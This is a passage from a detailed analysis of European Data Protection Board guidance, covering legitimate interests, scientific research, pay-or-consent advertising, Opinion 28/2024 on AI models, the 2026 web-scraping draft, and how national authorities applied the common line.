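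Keeping customers should pass as a legitimate interest, but necessity is harder to show. The Board asks whether the company could reasonably do just as well by less intrusive means. The company could offer every member the discount without analysing anyone's visits. That would probably keep as many members but cost a good deal more, and the company could argue either way about whether that is "just as well".

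For the balancing step, the Board tells the company to consider the nature and source of its interest, the effect on members, what members reasonably expect, and any safeguards that would reduce that effect. Most members would probably be pleased with a discount, but someone who had stopped coming because of an illness might find it unsettling that the company had noticed. Members know that the gate records their visits, but may not expect anyone to draw conclusions from them. Two careful authorities could both cite the guidelines and reach opposite decisions on the plan. The Board acknowledges that a proper assessment is "not a straightforward exercise".

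The company still learns something from the guidelines. The Board rejects two common beliefs, that legitimate interests are a last resort and that they are an easy way round consent. It also treats particular situations separately, including fraud prevention, network security and direct marketing. The company gets at least one firm answer on marketing, because the GDPR itself lets a member object at any time and requires the company to stop. But on whether the plan is lawful, which is the main question, the company gets a list of things to consider. The lawyer could roughly estimate the fine if the plan turned out to be unlawful, but can't say how likely that is.

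The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) combine a list of factors with something more definite. If a project counts as scientific research under the GDPR, researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose without testing whether the two purposes are compatible, keep data for longer, and refuse some requests for deletion. Until 2026 the Board's main statement on the term was a remark in its 2020 guidelines on consent, where it described research as a project that follows the methods, ethical standards and good practice of its field.

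The draft has six factors:

- a methodical and systematic approach
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field
- results that others can check and criticise
- independence, and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways

If a project meets all six factors, the Board presumes that it is scientific research. If the project misses any, the organisation has to justify the label, and its case is stronger the more factors the project meets.

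A research team can plan around that presumption, which makes it much more useful than a bare list. In the Board's first example, a drug company running a clinical trial meets every criterion, even though it hopes to make money from the drug. A shop that studies its customers to improve its marketing does not qualify. In a third example, a start-up investigates bias in generative AI with a university. The project has outside funding and an ethics board's approval, and it ends in a peer-reviewed paper, so it also qualifies.

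These cases are easy, though. Suppose the start-up runs the same study alone. Its staff have doctorates and follow a careful plan, but no ethics board reviews the work and the company publishes only a summary. It probably meets four of the factors. The Board names no minimum number and doesn't say that any one factor is essential. It does approve one case, a public database of school pupils' records that outside researchers can apply to use, while mentioning only five factors. So a project doesn't have to meet every factor, but the start-up still doesn't know whether four are enough.

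The draft also leaves out national law, as the Board acknowledges. The GDPR lets countries add their own conditions for research, including limits on the use of health and genetic data. A university running a medical study in ten countries would still have to look up ten sets of rules, however clear the Board's text became.

Some passages are vague even in final form. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB considers whether a platform makes an "automated decision" about people when its software chooses which posts to show them. The answer matters to every social network because the GDPR restricts automated decisions that seriously affect someone. After a consultation and a year of work, the Board concludes only that "it cannot be excluded". The same guidelines are clear on a related point. If a user picks the feed that doesn't rely on profiling,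 the platform should stop collecting and using personal data to profile that user.

Part of this contrast comes from the law. When the authorities wrote the fining guidelines, they were agreeing on how to use their own discretion, and they had their own past fines to study. The Board says the percentages reflect existing practice and several years of testing with fining models. With legitimate interests, the courts make the final decision, and the balance depends in principle on the circumstances of each case, so a percentage would be falsely precise. But that doesn't excuse the shortage of borderline examples. After eight years the authorities have decided many cases about legitimate interests, and a collection of the difficult ones would help the gym company more than another factor to consider.

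### What users have said

The evidence on whether readers find the guidelines clear is thin, and much of it comes from people with an interest in the answer.

The broadest source is the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The Commission drew on a public call for evidence, a standing group of organisations affected by the GDPR, member state governments, the Board itself, and interviews with national authorities by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. It found that authorities and outside organisations considered the Board's 35 guidelines useful but wanted better ones, sooner. Outside organisations also complained that the guidelines were often too long and theoretical, and that they neglected the GDPR's risk-based approach, which requires more precautions for risky uses of data than for harmless ones.

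The Commission doesn't say how many respondents held each view. People who answer a call for evidence also tend to have a complaint or a lobbyist, so small organisations such as dental practices are probably missing. The agreement between authorities and industry is more persuasive, because authorities have little reason to criticise texts they wrote themselves.

Respondents also asked the Board for guidelines on anonymisation, pseudonymisation, legitimate interests and scientific research. The Commission had already asked for research guidelines in 2020. On research, respondents wanted to know what the term meant, what role consent should play, which legal basis to use, and who was responsible when several organisations took part. The 2026 draft has a section on each of these four questions, even if the start-up working alone would like a firmer answer on the meaning of research.

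Disputes between the authorities are another sign of where the law was unclear. According to the European Commission, the most frequent subjects of formal objections in cross-border cases included the legal basis for using data and the size of fines. The Commission's figures run only to November 2023, about six months after the Board finalised its method for calculating fines, so they are of little use for judging whether the method has reduced disputes over fines.

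In January 2024 the campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, published a survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals. About 74% of them thought that an authority inspecting an average company would find relevant violations. This is weak evidence about how clear the law is, though the number is striking from people whose job is to prevent violations. A company may break a rule because nobody there understands it, or because its managers understand it but don't want to pay for compliance. noyb also files complaints against companies, and professionals who share its view that enforcement is lax may have been more likely to respond.

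The Board runs a survey every year as part of its duty to review its guidance. In earlier rounds it asked academics, lawyers, businesses and campaign groups. In 2025, the eighth round, it for the first time asked only national authorities, and 18 replied. All of them called the Board's work highly valuable, which is roughly what one would expect, since the authorities write the guidelines and sit on the Board.

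The authorities' answers are more informative about how the guidelines reach readers. Most authorities publish the Board's guidelines unchanged, several add national guidelines based on them, and a few rely only on the national versions. In those few countries, a firm that consults its regulator's guidance gets the Board's views secondhand. Some authorities also suggested that the Board give a clearer timetable for finishing documents after a consultation.

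None of these exercises directly tested whether the guidelines made the law clearer. The Board could do so cheaply by writing ten short cases and asking a few dozen firms, before and after they read a guideline, how they think an authority would decide each one. It could then compare their answers with the authorities' own. If the firms predicted those answers no better after reading the guideline, it would not have made the law clearer to them, however useful people said it was.

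### Too long, too abstract, too strict

Critics complain about the length of the guidelines. The fining guidelines run to 48 pages, those on legitimate interests to more than 40, and the draft on research to more than 60. Large companies have staff to read them, but the Commission said in 2024 that people without legal training in small firms and voluntary organisations should also be able to understand them.

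The complaint about strictness is harder to judge, because courts seldom rule on whether a guideline went too far. The clearest case is the pseudonymisation draft, part of which could not stand after the Single Resolution Board ruling. In other cases, critics may be objecting to a guideline because its answer is clear. In December 2025 the EDPB recommended that online shops should, as a general rule, let people buy without creating an account, with exceptions such as subscriptions. The Board derives this from the GDPR's duty to collect as little data as possible, though a shop owner could say the Board invented the rule, since the GDPR doesn't mention customer accounts. The owner can follow the recommendation without a lawyer, whereas the gym company would need one to apply the balancing test. The Board's vaguer texts draw fewer such objections, since they leave firms room to reach the answer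 they prefer.

The Board responded to the criticism mainly with *The Helsinki Statement on enhanced clarity, support and engagement* (2025), which it adopted at its July 2025 meeting. It promised timely, concise guidance that small organisations could use, along with checklists, answers to frequent questions and templates. It also promised to collect authorities' positions and court judgments in "case law"-style publications, which could supply the difficult examples that the guidelines lack. Finally, it committed to regular follow-ups on existing guidelines, with reviews where appropriate, which moves it a little closer to planned revision, though it set no dates.

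The Board has begun to publish plain summaries of its guidelines for non-experts. By the end of 2025 there were six, on legitimate interests, pseudonymisation, data breaches, blockchain, the right of access and the Digital Services Act. These are probably the most useful thing the Board has done for small firms. But four of the six were summaries of drafts, and a firm that relied on the pseudonymisation summary in early 2025 had to reconsider its approach after the Court's ruling that September. In December 2025 the Board also gave its drafters internal advice on keeping texts short and practical. The long research draft came out four months later, although much of the work on it must have been done before the advice was given.

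Templates are the most concrete of the promises. Before an organisation uses data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how it will reduce them. In April 2026 the Board published a common form for this, with a plain-language explainer (EDPB, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026). Organisations don't have to use the form and can keep their own method of analysing risk. After a consultation that ended in June, every national authority is supposed to start adopting it, either as its only form or as a model that its own form must match. The Board also planned a common form for 2026 for reporting data breaches to authorities.

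A form shows a company what to write down, which saves work if the company deals with several regulators. But the gym company could fill in every box of an impact assessment on its cancellation predictions and still not know whether an authority would accept the predictions.

### Questions the Commission took back to the legislators

In November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Some of the changes deal with questions that the Board had not finished answering, so the proposal roughly indicates which questions the Commission was no longer willing to leave to guidance.

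| Question | The Board's guidance in November 2025 | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| When are coded data personal? | A draft that a court ruling had partly overtaken | A definition of personal data that depends more on who holds the data |
| What is scientific research? | A remark in the 2020 guidelines on consent | A definition in the GDPR itself |
| Can AI developers rely on legitimate interests? | Draft guidelines, and an opinion on AI models | A provision confirming that they can, subject to the balancing test |
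| When must a firm report a data breach? | Final guidelines | A higher risk threshold and a longer deadline |
| When does a firm need an impact assessment, and in what form? | Separate national lists of risky uses | Common lists and a common template |

The first three rows cover subjects that organisations had raised with the Commission in 2024, and the Board had no final guideline that answered the question on any of them. The Commission's definition of research is close to the one in the Board's later draft, which cites the proposal among its sources. Three of the Board's six factors, on ethics, society's knowledge and new contributions to science, resemble the Commission's wording. If the legislators adopt the definition, firms will still need guidance on how much ethical review is enough.

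The row on data breaches differs because the Board had already explained when a firm must report a breach, and the Commission wanted fewer reports. Guidance can't reduce them, because a regulator can't raise a threshold set by the legislature. Guidance also couldn't make the narrower change proposed in May 2025, which would exempt most organisations with fewer than 750 staff from keeping records of how they use data, unless the use is likely to be high-risk. The Omnibus is therefore partly a judgement that guidance was unclear and partly a political decision to ask less of business, and the Commission had reasons to present the two together.

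The Board reacted similarly. The EDPB reports that it and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the higher threshold for reporting breaches, the longer deadline, and the common lists and templates. They had also welcomed the aim of the record-keeping proposal, as long as it did not weaken people's protection. They objected most strongly to the new definition of personal data, which they said went far beyond a technical amendment. The definition decides which data the GDPR covers, so a narrower one would remove some people's protection entirely, whereas a shorter form or a later deadline would not.

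The Commission also wanted the power to specify, through implementing acts, when coded data stop being personal for an organisation that holds them. Implementing acts are binding, so the research institute that receives a hospital's coded records could have relied on one with more confidence than on any guideline. The Board and the Supervisor objected to this too, arguing that the Commission should not use implementing acts to decide how far data protection law reaches.

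## Opinions on disputed questions: pay-or-consent advertising and AI models

The Board has used Article 64 opinions, which unlike guidelines have a legal deadline, to answer two of the most disputed questions in European data protection. The first was whether a social network may charge people who refuse tracking, and the second was when a company may train an AI model on personal data. The Board answered each in under four months, but firms and authorities are still arguing about what the answers mean for particular products.

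### Routine approvals and general questions

Most Article 64 opinions interest only the organisations involved. The routine ones, under Article 64(1), deal with measures such as binding corporate rules (multinationals' internal rules on sending data abroad, which need approval), criteria for data protection certificates, and national lists of risky uses of data. The EDPB had issued 217 of these opinions by the end of 2025, about 28 a year. All 29 from 2025 concerned corporate rules or certification.

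Suppose a Dutch chemicals group wants to send staff records to its offices in India and Brazil. The Dutch authority checks the group's rules for such transfers and sends the Board a draft approval, which it may not adopt during the period the Board has to respond. After receiving the Board's opinion, the authority has two weeks to tell the chair whether it will amend the draft. The Board has already published what such rules must contain, so it mostly checks the group's rules against those requirements.

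When the Board answers a general question under Article 64(2), it usually has no such text to check against. In 2024 it gave opinions of this kind on pay-or-consent advertising, AI models, facial recognition at airports, and how closely a company must check its suppliers' subcontractors. These opinions are much rarer than the routine ones, which are the only consistency opinions that the EDPB mentions in its account of 2025. They also tend to be controversial from the start, because authorities ask for them when the law is unsettled and a company's business may depend on the answer.

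The Board has eight weeks from the time the file is complete to adopt an opinion, or 14 for a complex subject, and a simple majority is enough. Opinions are also quicker than guidelines because the requesting authority has already framed the question, so the members don't have to agree on the scope of the text. The Board also saves time by adopting a final version without first putting a draft out for consultation.

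The drawback is that outsiders have little chance to correct mistakes. Before the opinion on AI models, the Board held one event for interested parties, in November 2024, and participants had no draft to criticise.

### Paying to avoid tracking

Social networks earn most of their money from behavioural advertising, meaning adverts chosen for each person based on their recorded activity. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, that users must be able to refuse such advertising without losing the whole service. The network should offer them an equivalent version without it, for an appropriate fee if necessary. In November 2023 Meta asked European users of Facebook and Instagram to either consent to behavioural advertising or pay a subscription starting at €9.99 a month.

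Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people give it freely, which is doubtful when the alternative is paying about €120 a year. In January 2024 the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities asked the Board under what conditions a large platform could obtain valid consent by offering this choice. The Board answered on 17 April with *Opinion 08/2024* (EDPB, 2024).

The Board concluded that in most cases a large platform will not obtain valid consent if it offers users only a choice between paying a fee and consenting to behavioural advertising. It advised platforms to consider adding a free version without behavioural advertising, which could still carry adverts matched to the subject of the page, for example. The Board did not require this third option, but an authority can count its absence against the platform. In a list of corrections published that October, the EDPB (2024) mentioned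 the missing free version alongside another threat to free choice, a fee high enough to deter people from refusing consent.

The Board did not say what fee would be too high or how many users make a platform "large", though it mentioned the size of the audience, the company's position in the market and the scale of its data use. An authority also has to consider how important the service is to the user's social or working life. Meta could tell from this that its two-option screen was unlikely to comply, but a dating site with a few million users could tell much less about its own position.

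Many newspapers offer readers the same choice, and the opinion does not settle whether they may. In April 2024 the Board promised guidelines on consent or pay with a wider scope, and it held an event on the subject that November. It did not adopt the guidelines in 2025, and they were not among the drafts it announced up to September 2026. The Board's draft with the Commission on the Digital Markets Act deals with consent but, like the opinion, covers only the largest platforms. Newspapers have therefore had to rely on their own data protection authorities, where those have taken a position.

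In November 2024 Meta added a free version with less personalised advertising, which resembles the Board's third option, and cut the price of the subscription. However, the Commission had opened a case against the two-option model under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024, and unlike the Board it could impose a fine. It ruled the model illegal in April 2025 (Newman, *Meta appeals to EU top court*, 2025). The Board's opinion may have influenced Meta, but its effect is hard to separate from the Commission's.

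A consumer law case may soon complicate this dispute. A German consumer association sued Meta over a claim on Facebook's 2015 registration page that the service "is and remains free". The Court of Justice of the European Union's adviser on the case thinks that handing over data for commercial use can be a form of payment, according to the Court's press release of 19 November, *Advocate General Medina* (2026). Her proposal does not bind the Court, and the case does not concern whether consent is valid under the GDPR. But if the Court agrees with her, Meta could argue that both of its original options had a price and that users merely chose how to pay. The authorities could answer that a person can't freely consent to giving up a fundamental right as the cheaper way to pay.

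### Meta's challenge to the opinion

Meta sued the Board in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, asking it to annul the opinion and award compensation (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 27 June 2024*, 2024). In a note titled *Case before the General Court of the European Union* (Council of the European Union, 2024), the Council's lawyers told member states that Meta was also challenging Article 64(2) itself. If that challenge had succeeded, the Board could have lost its only quick way of answering a general question.

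The General Court dismissed Meta's case on 29 April 2025 without deciding whether the Board had read the GDPR correctly. Lexxion's newsletter *Data Protection Insider, Issue 133* summarises the Court's main reasons. The Court could not annul the opinion because it doesn't bind Meta or anyone else outside the Board. The claim for compensation failed partly because a non-binding opinion could not directly cause the loss of revenue that Meta expected.

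Meta had also pointed out that Norwegian and EU judges might read the opinion differently, with no common court to settle the difference. Norway's authority helped request the opinion, but Norway is outside the EU, and its courts cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice as French or Irish courts can. The General Court did not think this practical problem made the opinion open to challenge.

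Meta appealed in July 2025 (case C-454/25 P), arguing that the lower court's reasoning was contradictory and insufficient, according to MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025). The appeal was still pending when the EDPB compiled its annual report for 2025, which includes court rulings up to February 2026.

In one of those rulings, on 10 February, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held that WhatsApp could directly challenge a binding decision of the Board, although the Board addresses such decisions to authorities. The law firm DAC Beachcroft suggests that companies might now be able to challenge opinions too. That seems optimistic, because WhatsApp won the point on the grounds that the decision was binding and left the Irish authority to carry it out. An authority that receives an opinion can depart from it, although it risks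 a referral to the Board for a binding decision.

In *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, Barczentewicz, who writes a newsletter on EU technology law, argues that authorities and businesses treat the Board's non-binding texts as law in practice, so the Board can write detailed rules that no EU court reviews directly. Barczentewicz considers this a serious gap. Readers took Opinion 08/2024 as more than suggestions. The law firm Hunton summarised it as finding that consent-or-pay models generally break the GDPR, whereas the General Court read it as calling for careful consideration of each model.

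The General Court replied that courts can still examine the question later. If an authority relies on the opinion to fine a platform, the platform can challenge the fine in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the Board was right. Barczentewicz expects such review to come too late. The WhatsApp case gives this some support, but it also shows that direct access to the EU courts isn't quick. WhatsApp challenged a 2021 decision and after more than four years had won only the right to have its arguments heard. A platform that redesigns its service to follow an opinion will probably never get a ruling, because no authority will have fined it.

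### From ChatGPT to an opinion on AI models

The Board reached its view on AI training in stages:

| Date | What happened | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| End of March 2023 | The Italian authority orders OpenAI to stop using Italians' data | 4 months |
| 13 April 2023 | The Board sets up a taskforce on ChatGPT | 4½ months |
| 23 May 2024 | The taskforce reports its preliminary views | Almost 18 months |
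| September 2024 | The Irish authority requests an opinion on AI models | 21 months |
| 17 December 2024 | The Board adopts Opinion 28/2024 | 24½ months |
| 7 July 2026 | The Board adopts draft Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping | 43 months |

The Italian authority objected that OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding information for users, a way to object to training, and an age check. Because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, it had no lead authority, and every national authority could have opened its own case and reached its own conclusion. The Board created the taskforce so that the national authorities could share information.

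The taskforce's report was short and cautious because several investigations were still open. It dealt separately with collecting data, preparing it, training on it, and handling users' prompts and the model's answers. It warned that people have not necessarily chosen to make their information public just because it appears on a public website. It also said that OpenAI could not avoid its duty of accuracy by telling users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The report gave OpenAI's competitors an idea of what investigators would ask, but it left open whether training on scraped data was lawful.

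In 2025 the Board widened the taskforce to cover generative AI in general. The Board describes it as a forum for exchanging information on investigations of companies with no establishment in Europe. The taskforce coordinates the authorities' cases and their public statements about them, while the Board issues its formal interpretations of the law in opinions and guidelines.

### What the Board decided about AI models

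The Irish authority is the lead regulator for several of the largest AI developers. In September 2024, hoping for a common European position, it asked the Board when an AI model counts as anonymous, whether developers and users of models can rely on legitimate interests, and what happens to a model if the developer trained it unlawfully.

The first question arises because a language model does not store its training texts but sometimes memorises passages from them. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and the developer can then delete the texts. Even so, researchers have got models to reproduce names and telephone numbers from their training data. If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to anyone who stores or shares it. The GDPR applies to an anonymous model only through the information that people put into it and get out of it.

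Hamburg's authority had argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data. In Opinion 28/2024 the Board rejected any such general answer and said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data by asking it questions are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. Developers can support a claim of anonymity by showing how they selected and cleaned the data, which techniques they used to limit memorisation, and how well the model withstood known attacks.

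The Board did not give a figure for "insignificant". Suppose a developer sends its model 100,000 prompts designed to extract personal data, and the model outputs one real telephone number. In the opinion, the Board tells developers to run and document such tests, but not whether this result would pass.

The Board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis if they meet the usual three conditions. It gave a conversational assistant, fraud detection and protection against cyberattacks as examples of interests that may be legitimate, but the developer must still meet the other two conditions, necessity and balancing. If the Board had ruled out legitimate interests, hardly any private company could have trained a general model on scraped European data, because developers can't realistically ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent.

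In the Board's opinion, the effect of unlawful training on later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the same company keeps using it, the authority has to judge whether the original breach also makes the later use unlawful. If the company makes the model truly anonymous before using it, the breach does not make the later use unlawful, although the company can still be fined for the training. This gives developers a strong reason to reduce memorisation. It also lets a company benefit from data it had no right to use, as long as nobody can extract the data from the model.

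A business that uses someone else's model has its own duty to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. An insurer that buys a model to draft customer letters, for example, should make an appropriate assessment, looking at factors such as where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The law firm Alston & Bird warns that businesses that neglect this can face enforcement. The Board said the depth of the assessment should reflect the risk, but an insurer can learn only what the developer is willing to disclose. The Board did not say how far the insurer must investigate if the developer refuses to answer.

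Authorities also kept a wide choice of remedies, including fining the developer, temporarily restricting the use of a model, and ordering the deletion of unlawfully used data. If lesser measures are not enough, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model. The Board did not say when that last step would be proportionate. The opinion also did not address sensitive data, such as information about health or political views, which the GDPR generally prohibits companies from using. Almost any large scrape of the web will contain such data.

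### What the draft on web scraping adds

The draft guidelines of July 2026 fill some of these gaps. The EDPB applies the opinion's general tests to private companies that collect web data for generative AI themselves, hire someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset another organisation has scraped. The draft does not cover companies that only trade in such datasets.

The Board now gives specific steps for data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than necessary. Before collecting anything, the developer should consider synthetic data, define precisely what it wants, and make an inventory of the data. It should filter out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions and locations, and leave out sites that typically contain risky data, including social networks used mainly by children. During collection it should remove items with a recognisable format, such as telephone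 numbers, and afterwards it should replace or disguise personal data where feasible. The Board accepts that a developer may need a very large dataset, provided that the personal data in it are necessary.

The developer should also avoid websites that clearly oppose scraping. Many sites do this with robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated visitors should not access, or with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit only humans. Authorities also consider these signals when they assess what people could reasonably expect. The Board thinks people can expect AI developers to collect what they post on an open platform that has warned its users about scraping, but not what they post on a platform that blocks scrapers and prohibits AI training. The lack of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

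This is one of the clearest passages in the draft, because an engineer can implement it in code. However, the robots.txt file is written by the website's owner, not by the people whose data are on the site. A local newspaper that allows scrapers may have published the name of a witness who would strongly object. The Board partly addresses this by telling developers to exclude publications that could expose people to abuse or harm, which is harder to automate than obeying a robots.txt file.

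Two examples show when a developer has to inform people individually. A developer that collects 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers can publish a notice on its website instead, because tracing the authors would take disproportionate effort. A company that collects the recent discussions, names and email addresses of 5,000 people from a closed group has to contact each of them.

The Board also gives the example of a company that scrapes voice recordings to build a voice generator without extra safeguards. It fails the balancing test, so it cannot rely on legitimate interests. In another example, a developer building a text model generally passes. It uses only open sources where people have clearly made the content public themselves, and excludes copyright material unless it is free to use or the owners have not opted out. It also limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs,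 helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources.

A developer of a general model would struggle to match the second example. Much of the web consists of people writing about other people, and a football report or a restaurant review includes information that its subjects did not publish themselves. The example shows that scraping can be lawful, but most developers fall between the careful text company and the careless voice company, and they still have to do the weighing themselves.

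### What nobody can yet do

The Board acknowledges the technical limits. A developer that crawls the web without narrow criteria may not know whose data it holds and may be unable to inform everyone affected. Once training is complete, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". Developers also can't always tell whether a page contains sensitive data until they have scraped it, so some sensitive data will probably get through any filter.

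The last problem is legally difficult because the GDPR has no exception for sensitive data collected by accident. The Board relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on search engines. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition on using sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant acting when someone asked it to remove a link. The Board thinks similar reasoning can apply to an AI developer if its activity is sufficiently like a search engine's and it collected the sensitive data only incidentally, could not reliably identify them beforehand, and takes steps to stop them spreading.

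Those steps continue throughout the model's life. The developer filters before collection, deletes sensitive data from the dataset as soon as it finds them, tests whether outsiders can extract them from the model, and monitors the outputs after release. If sensitive data appear in an answer, the developer must act at once, for example by strengthening its filters. The Board says developers should consider machine unlearning (removing particular information from a trained model) as these techniques mature. It also tells them to keep up with technical progress, so the standard can rise without a new guideline.

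The sharpest criticism of this approach comes from Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Court could be flexible with search engines because they can remove a result for one person and show that they have done so. A developer can't do the same with a trained model, and can only filter its output. On this view, the Board has extended the Court's leniency to AI developers even though they lack the ability that justified it.

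That objection is hard to answer for data that a model has memorised. A filter may fail, and someone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without one. But the Board does not treat the judgment as a general exemption, and requires developers to prevent extraction from the model as well as to filter its answers. Reading the law strictly could also make almost every large language model unlawful from the day its developer collected the data, which few authorities seem to want.

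Privacy World also complains that the Board requires developers to set precise criteria while conceding that they may not know what they have collected. It concludes that compliance will in practice mean "a defensible record of diligence" rather than proof that people are better protected, and wants the Board to say so openly. This seems right, and it matters for enforcement, because an authority must prove carelessness if the duty is to take reasonable steps, but a single leaked medical record could be enough if the duty is to achieve a result.

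The blog is less persuasive on the duty to inform people, where it claims that the Board essentially reserves the exception for archives, research and statistics. The Board does say that other organisations should not use the exception routinely, but in its example of the 20-year-old forum posts, an AI developer can use it.

### Factors or rules

Law firms that advise developers have generally welcomed the draft, with reservations. Wouter Seinen, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements*, thinks it gives important guidance without answering every question. Reed Smith emphasises that practical measures such as filtering, opt-out tools and published lists of scraped sites make a developer significantly more likely to pass the balancing test. Slaughter and May also finds the steps practical but says the bar remains high. A text with many steps and few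 firm answers suits these firms reasonably well, because they sell compliance advice.

The case for judging each model separately is that models differ widely. A small model that a hospital has trained on its own appointment letters may reveal more about individual patients than a far larger one trained on public web pages. Methods of extracting data also improve, so a model that passes every test this year may fail next year. If the Board had said in 2024 that language models never contain personal data, it would have left people without protection whenever a model reproduced their details, while saying that they always do would have given developers less reason to reduce memorisation.

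Critics reply that a developer has to decide before it trains a model, whereas an authority judges afterwards. Barczentewicz calls the AI opinion an example of "privacy myopia", meaning that the authorities put privacy above other rights and interests. A developer who shares this view will expect them to resolve doubtful cases against it, and a list of factors will not reassure it. Privacy campaigners worry instead that a company with good lawyers can find support for almost any plan in the same list.

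I think the Board could have met much of this criticism by publishing examples of what passes and what fails, which is compatible with assessing each case individually. It did this for web scraping in July 2026, nineteen months after the opinion. Even three or four worked examples in December 2024 would have given developers something to compare their plans with while they trained several generations of models. The 14-week limit partly explains why the opinion didn't include any, but the Board could have published them in a supplement a few months later.

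The draft is also not yet final. Less than three weeks before the consultation closed on 30 October 2026, the Board published a four-page summary for AI developers. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes the summary as the clearest signal of which parts the Board considers practical. The privacy professionals' association IAPP expects small changes rather than a new structure, so developers can probably start building to the draft now. Until the Board adopts a final text, each authority has to apply the opinion's factors largely on its own, and they have not all treated AI training in the same way.

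## How consistently national authorities applied the common line

The Board publishes a single interpretation of the GDPR, but about thirty national authorities apply it, and many also write their own guidance. In *The European Data Protection Board*, Mustert and Santos (2025) compared the Board's guidelines with national ones and found that national guidelines sometimes differ from the Board's and sometimes from each other.

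They attribute the inconsistency partly to the Board producing guidance unevenly, which leaves national authorities to write their own. They also point out that the Board's guidance is not binding, so authorities can interpret the GDPR differently even after the Board gives its view. They would keep the Board fully independent while it drafts guidance and hold it accountable for the results afterwards, but they warn that some kinds of accountability would threaten that independence.

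The cases need examining as well as the guidelines, because authorities that publish the same guideline can reach different decisions, and conflicting guidelines do little harm if authorities still decide cases alike.

### Cookie banners

Since 2021 the campaign group noyb has filed hundreds of complaints about cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. The Board set up a taskforce in September 2021 to coordinate how authorities handled the complaints, and the taskforce reported in January 2023, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces Belgian regulator to reconsider dismissed noyb cookie case*. noyb's *Cookie Report 2024* (2024) compares the taskforce's conclusions on eight issues with guidelines and decisions from national authorities. The issues include missing reject buttons, pre-ticked boxes, misleading colours and consent that is harder to withdraw than to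 give.

Most of the taskforce's members agreed that a cookie banner with an "accept" button must let people refuse on the same screen. A few disagreed, because the EU directive on cookies does not mention a reject button. The members could not agree on a general standard for colours and contrast, so each authority judges these banner by banner.

The Board's guidance can still bring countries closer together. Spain's authority used to accept banners that put the option to refuse on a second screen. In July 2023 it changed its guide to match the Board's guidelines on deceptive design and gave websites until January 2024 to adapt.

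The common line did not remove every difference. The Irish authority tells websites to ask for consent again after six months, while the Spanish one allows up to 24 months. The Board's guidelines on consent recommend refreshing it at appropriate intervals but do not specify a length. A hotel chain with websites in both countries must either ask its Spanish visitors four times as often as their authority requires or run two systems.

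### Five authorities on AI training

The authorities were further apart on AI training, because they disagreed about whether it could be lawful at all.

In May 2024 the Dutch authority announced that scraping by companies and private individuals was almost always illegal, with narrow exceptions such as a company collecting news about itself. One of its main arguments was that a purely commercial interest could not be "legitimate". It had already used that argument to fine the Dutch tennis federation €525,000 for selling members' details to sponsors. But in October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in the federation's case that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful, although the company must still pass the necessity and balancing tests. In May 2025 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on the conditions for developing generative AI lawfully.

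France's CNIL had been more permissive from the start. In draft guidance in June 2024, it accepted that developers could often rely on legitimate interests, even for scraped data, if they took precautions. Developers in Amsterdam and Paris planning the same dataset that summer could have received opposite advice. The CNIL confirmed its position a year later, telling developers to define beforehand what they would collect, delete irrelevant data and avoid sites that block scrapers. The Board's July 2026 draft on web scraping lists much the same precautions, so the French guidance was probably one of its models.

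Hamburg's authority was lenient about finished models, but the Board rejected its general claim that language models store no personal data.

Italy acted mainly through individual cases. Three days after the Board adopted its opinion on AI models, the Italian authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. In January 2025 the authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

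The Irish authority had the most to decide, as the lead authority for Meta, Google and X. In June 2024, after noyb had complained to eleven national authorities, it asked Meta to postpone training AI on Europeans' posts, and Meta agreed. In August it took X to the High Court in Dublin for using posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. The authority then asked the Board for the opinion.

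### Meta's training in 2025

In April 2025, four months after the opinion, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on adult users' public posts and comments and their conversations with its chatbot, unless they objected.

The Irish authority had reviewed the plan and asked for changes, but it did not stop the training. On 21 May it listed what Meta had agreed to, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form and better filters. It also asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working. The Dutch authority was urging people to object before the deadline, and Hamburg's authority was preparing a three-month emergency order under Article 66 that would have stopped Meta from using German users' data.

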